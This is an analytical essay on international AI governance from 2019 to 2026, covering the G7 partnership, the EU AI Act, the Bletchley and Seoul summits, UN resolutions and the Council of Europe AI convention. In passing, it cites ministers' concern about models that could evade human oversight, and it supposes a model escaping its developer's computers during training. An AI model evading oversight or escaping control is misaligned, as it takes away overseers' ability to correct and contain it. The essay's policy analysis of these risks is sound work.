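The United States helped write the OECD principles but stayed out of the Canadian and French project for nearly two years, the only G7 country to do so. Its officials argued that too much focus on regulation would hold back American innovation. They also worried that the new group would conflict with the OECD's work, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020).

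By May 2020, negotiators had changed the group's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said American officials had worked to make clear that it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020).

Kratsios's main public reason for joining was to counter China. He acknowledged that the Trump administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements, but called this one an important check on China's approach to AI. He said Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance. In an opinion piece excerpted in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he described Chinese health codes that determined who could go out during the pandemic, and wrote that nations faced "a stark choice"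 about which vision of AI would prevail. France's digital minister, Cédric O, had already warned Washington that its absence would help China, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020).

Competition with China most likely gave the United States a reason to join the group, but it joined only once membership no longer threatened to bring regulation. Rivalry alone doesn't fully explain the timing. Kratsios had accused Beijing of building "an advanced authoritarian state" in a November 2019 speech covered by MeriTalk, yet the United States stayed out for another six months. By his account, the pandemic made the fear more urgent during that time, but the group's remit had also changed.

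American officials also had a commercial motive. Kratsios compared the partnership to a 2019 meeting in Prague, where the United States and 31 other countries agreed on security standards for 5G networks. Many people saw those standards as aimed at the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE. He told Bloomberg that both initiatives were meant to limit Chinese companies' expansion abroad. Kratsios may also have cared about civil liberties, but his public statements do not show how much each motive mattered to him.

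### The argument that democracies should write the rules

Kratsios welcomed the OECD principles in 2019 as a commitment by "America and likeminded democracies", according to Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*. The argument for leaving the rules to such countries starts from accountability. Democracies have stronger ways to correct a mistake than one-party states do, because courts and newspapers can expose an abusive system and voters can then remove the government that approved it.

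Rules that look technical can determine how long a camera network stores faces, or whether someone refused a loan can challenge the decision. A government that already has to respect privacy and free speech at home is more likely to write those protections into such rules.

The last step in the argument concerns who sets standards first. Wright (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms*, a paper for the US-funded National Endowment for Democracy, warned that authoritarian regimes were ready to shape global surveillance to suit themselves unless democracies strengthened their own norms. Once many police forces have bought compatible equipment, replacing it is expensive, so an early standard can last even if few people would choose it again.

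Brookings, a Washington think tank, raised a related worry about technical standards in its 2021 report *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*. It wrote that the state directs standard-setting in China, whereas most democracies leave it largely to industry. Brookings wanted to draw China into industry-led standard-setting because it feared that the world would otherwise end up with two incompatible sets of standards.

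The claim that authoritarian norms would spread was partly a forecast. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) reported that Chinese companies were exporting the technology behind China's surveillance system, but found no evidence that another government had replicated surveillance on that scale.

### Objections and replies

A club of democracies leaves out China, so its rules offer little protection against weakest-link risks. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) similarly think no broad consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree.

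But they also expect like-minded allies to cooperate most deeply, because a wider group shares less common ground. They therefore propose starting with a core group and expanding it. The OECD's principles set a precedent. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted them, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set drawn from them. Endorsing a list of principles required very little of Beijing, though, and a partnership that American officials present as a check on China may make China less willing to accept more demanding rules. Starting with a core group works best for domestic rights, since a democracy can protect its own citizens from unfair automated decisions whatever China does.

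Democracies also disagree about how to regulate AI. *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI* (Knight, 2020) reported that the White House issued principles in January 2020 calling for as little government interference as possible. The European Commission was preparing legislation at the time. Surveillance is not limited to authoritarian governments either. Carnegie recalls the revelations of the 1970s about American agencies such as the FBI and CIA.

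Supporters can reply that the American press and Congress exposed those abuses, as accountability requires. Brookings adds that democracies can cooperate while keeping different laws. This is a fair defence of loose cooperation, but it weakens the claim that democracies are ready to write the rules. The United States joined the Global Partnership only after making sure that the group would not set rules.

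The hardest objection to answer is that most of the people affected by AI live outside the group of countries that are coordinating. Accountability is the main strength of the democratic argument, but a French minister answers to French voters, not to a Kenyan denied a loan by an imported AI system. UNESCO's members acknowledged in 2021 that low- and middle-income countries had been "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate" and that the most technologically advanced countries had a "responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced". Governments still disagree over which forum to use. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and EU objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

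One reply is that including every government would not ensure that every person is represented, because an unelected government can't show that its people agree with it. Another is that the group can grow. The OECD invites non-members to adhere to its principles, and India, now the world's most populous country, helped found the Global Partnership. Foreign buyers may also benefit when a company builds privacy protections into a product it sells everywhere.

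These replies show that universal forums have a legitimacy problem too, but that does not give democracies a mandate to decide for people elsewhere. Kerry and colleagues partly concede this. They want poorer countries to have more access to the bodies that write AI standards, so that the standards are more legitimate and fit different needs.

### The European Union's other route

The EU can also spread rules without an international agreement. A company that wants to sell in its large, rich market must follow EU law. If making a separate European version costs more than it saves, the company will sell the compliant version everywhere. Other governments may then copy the law, partly because their own exporters already comply with it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. The computer ethicist Kay Mathiesen applied similar reasoning to the G7 when the United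 States joined the Global Partnership, telling the Associated Press that American firms might have had to follow other members' rules even if the country had stayed out.

How well this works for AI depends on how easily a company can treat Europeans differently. A developer is unlikely to train a second frontier model just for Europe, so safeguards it builds in during training will probably reach everyone. But it can easily switch off a feature in Europe, or release a product there months later, and keep the original version everywhere else.

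The EU's leverage comes much more from its customers than from its developers. Kerry and colleagues cite estimates that put total AI investment at $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. If European rules became costly enough, a foreign company could stay out of the European market for a while, and Europeans would have few frontier models of their own to use instead.

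In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which Brookings called the first attempt at a comprehensive law on AI. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, put duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, and left most others alone. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch complained in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) that the draft lacked UNESCO's language on banning mass surveillance. The EU's bans were narrower than UNESCO's, but companies and public authorities would have to obey them.

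The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added them before the Act entered into force in August 2024. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. The EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027.

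As of December 2026, the rules for frontier developers are in force, but the high-risk duties, which are closer to the human rights aims of 2019 to 2021, do not yet apply. Until they do, companies have less reason to build the protections those duties require into products for Europe, and fewer of those protections can spread to other countries through the Brussels effect.

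## Catastrophic risk becomes a reason to cooperate, 2023

In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British parliament, wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were more mundane. It also suggested that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Britain held its summit in 2023, four years later than the committee had suggested, and the main subject was catastrophic risk.

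### Chatbots and a one-sentence warning

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had 100 million users within two months. At the time, Britain let existing regulators police particular uses of AI and did not regulate the development of models. Ritchie and colleagues write that ChatGPT increased concern that this approach was not enough. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street and described how fast AI was advancing. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

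On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The three company heads signed it, as did hundreds of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. The statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction or propose any policy, which probably made it easier for people with different views to sign.

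Some critics suspected the companies of advertising, since a firm may gain if the public thinks its product is powerful enough to end the world. That is a good reason to distrust the executives, but it applies much less to the more than 100 AI professors who signed. Other critics, including Human Rights Watch, wanted scientists to concentrate on known harms.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered that October, Sunak (2023) quoted the statement. He called loss of control the least likely of the dangers and said some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders should act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and the developers themselves were giving the warning. This is an argument from expected harm, in which a small probability of an enormous loss can justify a burdensome precaution.

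### The Security Council debate

Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023 to convene the Council's first debate on AI. The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023) contains the 15 members' speeches. James Cleverly, Britain's foreign secretary, said the basic reason for acting together was that "AI knows no borders". He warned that AI could help states and armed groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace". He welcomed calls for a new UN body, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of its models.

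Mozambique took loss of control more seriously than the United States did. Its deputy foreign minister said that some models already had capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, and that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged of an existential risk. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework without waiting for such evidence. China's ambassador wanted humanity to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". The American representative spoke instead about disinformation, bias and cyber operations, and still relied on the human rights argument of the previous five years, saying that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Japan's minister appealed to democratic values.

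Members also disagreed about where to hold the discussion. Brazil preferred the General Assembly and thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security matter. Ghana's representative said the wider UN membership had "an equal stake". Brazil and Ghana were also asking for a forum where they would have more influence, because every state has one vote in the Assembly, while five permanent members have a veto in the Security Council. China supported a central role for the UN and condemned "exclusive small clubs".

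Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI. Its representative saw no concrete evidence yet linking AI to threats to peace, and opposed any oversight body with authority above states. The Council took no vote.

### What the Bletchley Declaration says

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Declaration on 1 November 2023. They included the whole G7, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and three African states, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Russia did not endorse it. Britain had decided which countries to invite, and the other 165 UN members did not contribute to the text. New Zealand joined a year later.

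*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* covers harms from AI already used in housing, employment and justice, including bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content. It also covers frontier AI, where the signatories feared deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. The declaration does not use the word "extinction" or mention military AI.

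The signatories called many AI risks "inherently international" but did not explain why. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, came a little closer to an explanation by stating that AI poses risks "in ways that do not respect national boundaries". The signatories' worries about biotechnology and cybersecurity suggest their reasoning, since an engineered virus or malicious code can spread far beyond the country whose safeguards failed. The claim is weaker for a biased hiring tool, which a national court can usually deal with, and this may be why the drafters wrote "many risks" rather than "all".

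The signatories called the risks international but left most of the response to each country. They promised to build "respective risk-based policies" and recognised twice that approaches may vary with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Their text uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times. They said frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The signatories' firmest promises were to support a research network and to meet again in 2024.

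A government could therefore keep every promise in the Declaration without passing a law, as Britain did. Sunak had said in October that Britain would not rush to regulate a technology that nobody fully understood. Ritchie and colleagues report that the government elected in 2024 promised rules for the most advanced models but had not introduced them by mid-2025.

The Declaration links safety to human rights and development in its opening lines. It states that AI could improve wellbeing and prosperity, and that AI should be safe in order to realise these benefits. A government that cares mostly about growth can therefore accept safety as a way to achieve it. The Declaration also states that human rights, fairness and privacy need attention, and that AI could help people enjoy their rights.

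But the three aims do not have equal weight. The signatories "resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks but only "welcome" policies that could help developing countries. Both items on their agenda for future work concern safety. At the summit, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, but Britain alone had already put £100 million into its own AI safety taskforce.

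According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), delegates expressed "a range of views" on which risks should come first, and some suggested that AI's effects on society might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Because the Declaration included rights and development, governments could endorse it without first settling that disagreement.

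### The British dispute over China

Sunak's invitation to China divided the Conservative Party. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. PoliticsHome quoted his summit representative, Matt Clifford, as writing that the conversation had to include "some countries with whom we have profound differences".

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Truss said Beijing used technology to oppress millions of people, and that no reasonable person expected it to keep an agreement "given their cavalier attitude to international law", as Forrest and Devlin reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023). She also cited Britain's decision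 to remove Huawei from its 5G network. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement".

Some critics of Beijing disagreed with her. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted that China might watch what others were doing and then go its own way, but thought it wrong to shut it out before the conversation began.

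The Huawei comparison is weak. Removing a supplier's equipment reduces Britain's exposure to that supplier, but Britain would still be exposed to Chinese AI models if Chinese officials did not attend. Truss's point about trust is stronger, and the British government partly acted on it by inviting China only to the first day.

On the second day, ten countries and the EU met the leading Western AI companies and agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists neither China nor any Chinese company among the participants. Britain thus asked China to agree to a description of the risks, but included only governments that Sunak called "like-minded" in the work that involved access to companies' models.

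In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that events had proved wrong both the critics who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree to anything. China's signature did prove the second group wrong, but it did not disprove Truss's prediction that China would break its promises, and the Declaration contains almost nothing that a government could break. Still, Ritchie and colleagues describe it as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The two governments later opened their own talks.

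### Must the hosts of frontier developers be in the room?

Sunak's defence of the invitation is one case of a general argument for including countries that have frontier developers. A government can order a company on its territory to run a test, open its records or stop training a model. Other governments can usually do little more than keep the finished product out of their markets, which doesn't protect them if a criminal abroad misuses it. An agreement that leaves out a country with frontier developers leaves those developers free to carry on, which matters most for weakest-link risks.

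Governments that host AI companies may also know more about frontier systems than other governments do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Security Council that there were no standards or even best practices for testing these systems, and that companies therefore had an information advantage over governments. A host government can reduce that advantage more easily because the engineers and computers are within its jurisdiction.

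The objection is that this rewards power by giving a seat to countries whose companies can endanger everyone else, while countries that can only suffer the harm have to wait for an invitation. If governments gain influence over the rules by building frontier models, more of them have a reason to build, which makes the race harder to slow. Countries with frontier companies can also demand weaker wording in return for signing. Delegates at Bletchley acknowledged that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects.

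Supporters can reply that inspection rules won't work without the consent of the countries hosting the inspectors. This is true, but it only shows that the hosts must take part, not that they should write the rules alone or that other countries should have less say over how much risk is acceptable. A forum could include the hosts and still give every member an equal vote, although a powerful host might then leave.

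Britain did not apply the argument consistently. For the testing agreement, political trust mattered more than whether a country hosted developers. China has frontier developers but was absent on the second day, while Australia and Singapore took part even though none of the companies present came from either country.

### Two rival texts

Two other texts appeared in the fortnight before the summit. Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries linked to China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later, China's ambassador sent it to the UN secretary-general (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

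The G7 had begun its own project, the Hiroshima Process, in May. Its leaders said then that rules on AI should fit their shared democratic values, according to Computing's *G7 leaders advocate for global AI standards*. On 30 October they issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* sets out 11 principles, mainly for developers. They include testing models before and after release, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights from theft. The governments also told developers not to build or deploy AI in a way that "undermines democratic values" or poses substantial risks to safety and human rights. Each jurisdiction could implement the principles in its own way.

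China wrote mainly about relations between states. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called on AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". It said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and wanted talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

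Both texts recommend risk-based testing, protection of personal data and action against bias and terrorist misuse. China was more explicit about loss of control, writing that AI should always remain "under human control", while the G7 asked developers to respect "human-centricity". China's text lists democracy among humanity's common values but does not use the phrase "human rights".

The G7's and China's principles differ most in what foreigners may criticise. Under the G7's, a developer that helps a government silence its opponents does wrong even if local law permits it, whereas China's require foreign companies to obey local law, including censorship laws. China's sovereignty clause would therefore protect much of what the American representative had condemned at the Security Council.

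Each appeal also served the interests of the governments making it. Shared democratic values justify a group that includes the United States and leaves out China. Equal rights to AI support China's complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, which most likely refers to American limits on China's access to advanced chips. China also wanted decisions by consensus, which would let any government, including China's, block a rule it disliked.

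Developing countries had reasons to like the Chinese text. China promised them more "representation and voice" and a process at the UN, where they all have seats, while the G7 (2023) offered to consult governments outside the group. Neither text included a specific commitment of money or computing power.

All seven G7 governments and China could nevertheless sign the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions neither democracy nor sovereignty. The G7 got a reference to human rights, and the clauses on national circumstances gave China much of what it wanted from a mention of sovereignty.

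### Agreeing on the facts first

Before the summit, Sunak said that countries had no shared understanding of AI's risks and could not work together without one. He proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The countries at Bletchley agreed, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair what became the International AI Safety Report. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025.

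Governments limited the report to summarising existing research on frontier AI, without making policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Participating countries would nominate representatives to an advisory panel, and Britain would supply the secretariat. The UK government says that neither industry nor any government influenced the content of the full edition.

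Agreement on facts could make agreement on policy easier. Shared evidence can narrow disagreements about the size of the harm, which can by themselves keep governments from negotiating. Governments have less reason to fight over the text of a finding about what models can do, because accepting it does not commit them to a law. Each country has an adviser on the panel, so it will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome finding as foreign propaganda. Governments that cannot test models themselves also get an alternative to the companies' accounts.

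Evidence can't settle every disagreement between governments. For example, two governments may agree on the probability that a model will help someone make a biological weapon and still disagree about how much economic growth to give up to prevent it.

Governments at the Security Council also used the demand for evidence in opposite ways. Mozambique called for treaty negotiations if credible evidence emerged, while Russia wanted experts to assess the risks first and expected this to take years. The governments that commissioned the report at Bletchley did not say how much evidence would oblige them to act.

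## Human rights, safety and development in the agreements of 2024

The governments at Bletchley put safety first and gave less weight to human rights and development. In 2024 governments wrote five more texts on AI, each ranking the three aims differently. The United States and China each led a resolution through the UN General Assembly. A smaller group of governments agreed on a text in Seoul, the Council of Europe finished the first treaty on AI, and the UN's members agreed on a Global Digital Compact. Only the treaty is legally binding, and it had not entered into force by late October 2026.

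### The five texts side by side

| Text | Whom it protects | From what | What states agreed to do | Binding? | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 (March) | Everyone, especially people in developing countries | Exclusion from AI's benefits, discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents, misuse | Help developing countries, stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law, encourage testing | No | United States (proposer), China and 122 others; no vote |
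| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement (May) | The public | Severe risks from advanced AI, exclusion from its benefits | Cooperate on governance and on the science of AI safety | No | Ten countries and the EU (declaration); 27 countries and the EU (statement) |
| Resolution 78/311 (July) | Developing countries | Falling further behind in AI | Share training, knowledge, finance and technology | No | China (proposer) and over 140 co-sponsors; unanimous |
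| Framework Convention (open for signature from September) | Individuals and democratic institutions | Violations of rights, damage to elections and courts | Provide remedies, manage risks, set up independent oversight | Yes, for those that ratify, once in force | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU has ratified |
| Global Digital Compact (September) | Everyone, especially people without digital access | Digital divides, unsafe online spaces, badly governed AI | Build skills and capacity, promote human oversight, create a scientific panel and a dialogue | No | UN members, by consensus |

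The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024. The United States proposed it, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The American representative warned that fake content could damage elections in a year when more than half the world's population would vote. She also wanted to prevent governments from using AI to undermine peace and human rights. But much of her speech was about using AI for development, such as predicting floods and diagnosing disease earlier, as summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

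American diplomats had worked on the wording with more than 120 countries, which must have included many developing ones, and developing countries' interests come first in the text. In *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), as held in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Assembly begins by resolving to close the gaps in access to AI between and within countries. In the fifth paragraph, it calls on governments to "refrain from or cease the use of" systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. In the sixth, it encourages testing before release, incident reporting and better security. The resolution does not mention loss of control, although the American representative had said that the world must govern AI "rather than have it govern us".

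China proposed resolution 78/311, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). In the resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), members noted with concern that gaps in access "continue to widen" and agreed that all states should have equal opportunities to design and use AI. They encouraged richer countries to offer training, joint laboratories and technical assistance. The South Centre (2024), an organisation of developing countries, describes the aim as AI that is "ethical, equitable, and beneficial to all".

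The Chinese resolution, 78/311, shows signs of bargaining. China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 did not use the phrase "human rights", but in the resolution the Assembly wrote that human rights "must be respected". China had wanted talks at the UN about an institution to govern AI, but the resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in development cooperation. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", probably a reference to American limits on China's access to advanced chips, though it names neither country.

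Both resolutions exclude military AI, and both say countries should transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so an American chip company or a Chinese AI laboratory can refuse to share anything. Neither resolution commits a government to a sum of money. Washington and Beijing gave up little by supporting each other's resolutions, so what each proposed is better evidence of its priorities than what it supported. The American resolution tied human rights to development, while the Chinese one was entirely about development.

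The Seoul summit took place between the two resolutions. On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement the next day. China and Brazil had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither is listed as a signatory in "The World and Japan" Database (2024). The ministers described severe risks more concretely than the Bletchley signatories had, citing models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight.

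In September 2024 all members agreed on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which covers digital technology in general. The first of its five objectives is to close digital divides, and the last concerns AI governance. The members called the inclusive participation of all states and other stakeholders the compact's "cornerstone". On AI, they promised to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" it and to promote human oversight, according to ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. They also agreed to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Tanner and colleagues report first met in July 2026.

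### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-members, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico, helped draft it, but no African state did. In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says that the drafters wanted states to apply the human rights they had already accepted, such as privacy and equality, to AI from its design to its retirement, and did not intend to create new rights.

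Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and the system wrongly refuses a family. A state that is party to the convention would have to make sure that the city keeps records about the system, that the family can get enough information to contest the decision, and that the family can complain to a competent authority. The state should also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The duty to provide remedies applies only as far as the state's international obligations already require them and its legal system allows them.

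To protect democracy and the rule of law, parties must take measures that seek to stop anyone from using AI to undermine elections, parliaments or the independence of judges. They must also try to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The explanatory report suggests, for example, better cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections.

Parties must also identify and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. They must consider the severity and probability of a system's effects, monitor the system, and, "where appropriate", require testing before its first use. Each party must assess whether to ban uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. The convention doesn't name any such use, although UNESCO's members had singled out social scoring and mass surveillance in a non-binding text in 2021.

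Many of the duties require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough may not have to change them. Every party must have an independent domestic body to check compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years and periodically after that. But no international court or inspector enforces the convention. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and can leave with a little over three months' notice.

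The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence altogether and exempts activities that protect a state's national security interests, whoever carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It therefore applies to a police force that uses face recognition to find burglars, but not to an intelligence service that uses the same software to track a foreign spy. The exemption is dangerous in cases between these two, since governments often describe protesters or journalists as security threats. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly had wanted to limit the exemption, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

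Another exemption affects frontier AI more directly. The convention doesn't apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that escapes from its developer's computers during training could do that. But a regulator would have to recognise the danger in advance to treat the training as covered, and the developer would have a strong incentive to say that its tests were harmless.

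### The choice left to each party on private companies

Private firms build nearly all frontier models, so the convention's importance for frontier AI depends on what parties require of those firms. All the duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that screens visa applications for a ministry. For other companies, each party can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. A party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

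Norway has said it will apply the convention's full duties to private companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Because countries have this choice, one with large AI companies could ratify the convention and subject those companies only to a voluntary code. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally, and wanted European governments to apply it in full to companies.

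Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the negotiating setting affected how the treaty covers both groups. The choice probably helped countries with different regulatory approaches accept the same text. Membership widened, but the treaty became weakest where most of the power over frontier models lies. Even the EU's stronger option has a gap until the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply.

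Twenty states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. Fifteen of the states are Council of Europe members, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The United States signed on the first day, under Biden, but has not ratified the convention. On 15 May 2026, the EU became the first to ratify it, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

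The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from members. If the fifth came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Until then, signatories should not defeat its purpose under the general law of treaties, but they don't have to carry out its duties.

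China and India did not help draft the convention, so they can't sign it. After it enters into force, the Council of Europe may invite other countries to join if all the parties agree. The treaty will therefore probably remain an agreement among Europe and some of its partners for several years, although its drafters described it as a "globally applicable legal framework".

### Human rights and safety as grounds for rules

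Human rights have the great advantage that much of the law already exists. States have had treaties on discrimination, privacy and fair trials since the 1960s, and judges know how to apply them. A woman rejected by a biased hiring program can argue that the employer broke the law and ask a court for compensation or a new decision, without waiting for governments to agree on which models are dangerous.

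Rights also apply when a government does harm on purpose. A face recognition system could be accurate and secure, and a government could still use it to arrest everyone who went to a demonstration. Engineers might reasonably call the system safe, but a human rights lawyer would ask whether the government had any right to identify the demonstrators.

Human rights law is poorly suited to rare, large-scale harms. Suppose a company releases a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, nobody dies, so there is no victim to bring a complaint. In the remaining case, many victims will live in countries whose courts have no power over the company, and compensation cannot help those who have died.

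Human rights lawyers can reply that governments have a duty to protect life before anyone dies, and the convention's risk management rules do cover future harm. This reply is good but incomplete, because the convention doesn't give regulators a way to decide whether a risk of one in 1,000, or one in a million, is too high.

Safety rules are better suited to that decision because they address what a system might do. A government can require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, protect it from theft and delay its release without first identifying a victim. Governments that disagree about free speech can still agree about safety, since an engineered virus would kill people in democracies and dictatorships alike. This helps explain why China could endorse the Bletchley Declaration.

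A regulator that looks only for catastrophes will miss a lot of harm. If a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to 2% more applicants from one ethnic group than from another, no single refusal looks like an emergency, but thousands of families may lose the chance to buy a home. Surveillance can be overlooked in the same way. The International AI Safety Report now leaves out bias and privacy, which is reasonable for a scientific report but would be a serious gap in a legal system.

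The two aims can also conflict. To catch someone who is asking a model for help with a weapon, a company may have to monitor many people's private conversations. People who want to challenge a decision need information about the system, but publishing everything could help an attacker. Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about tests, except for sensitive details such as those on chemical and biological hazards or ways to break safeguards, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute.

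These conflicts are a good reason to write rules that cover both aims. Someone has to decide how much monitoring is acceptable, and an agency responsible only for preventing attacks will tend to ask for more. Both aims also require much of the same work. A developer that documents its model, tests it before release and records incidents creates evidence that both a court and a safety institute can use. In resolution 78/265, the Assembly encouraged testing for security flaws and for bias, and asked that privacy be protected during the tests. The convention's drafters list the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired them.

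A government with a long list of aims may carry out only the ones it likes. The aims are also vaguely worded. Standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018, but had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Rules that combine these aims will probably work best if each body has a clear job. Courts and equality regulators can deal with individual complaints, and a technical agency with power over developers can deal with catastrophic risks, as long as human rights law limits what that agency may do.

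Development matters to both human rights and safety, because a country without trained officials can neither investigate a complaint about a loan nor test a model. But giving more countries access to powerful systems creates more places from which someone could steal or misuse them. In resolution 78/311, UN members encouraged each other to weigh the risks of open-source AI, but did not discuss how to protect models from theft. Governments that want wider access and greater safety would need to pay for security as well as for computers and training.

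### Who should have a say

*Governing AI for Humanity* is the final report of an advisory body that the UN secretary-general set up in October 2023. The body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 statement, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of these, and that only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven.

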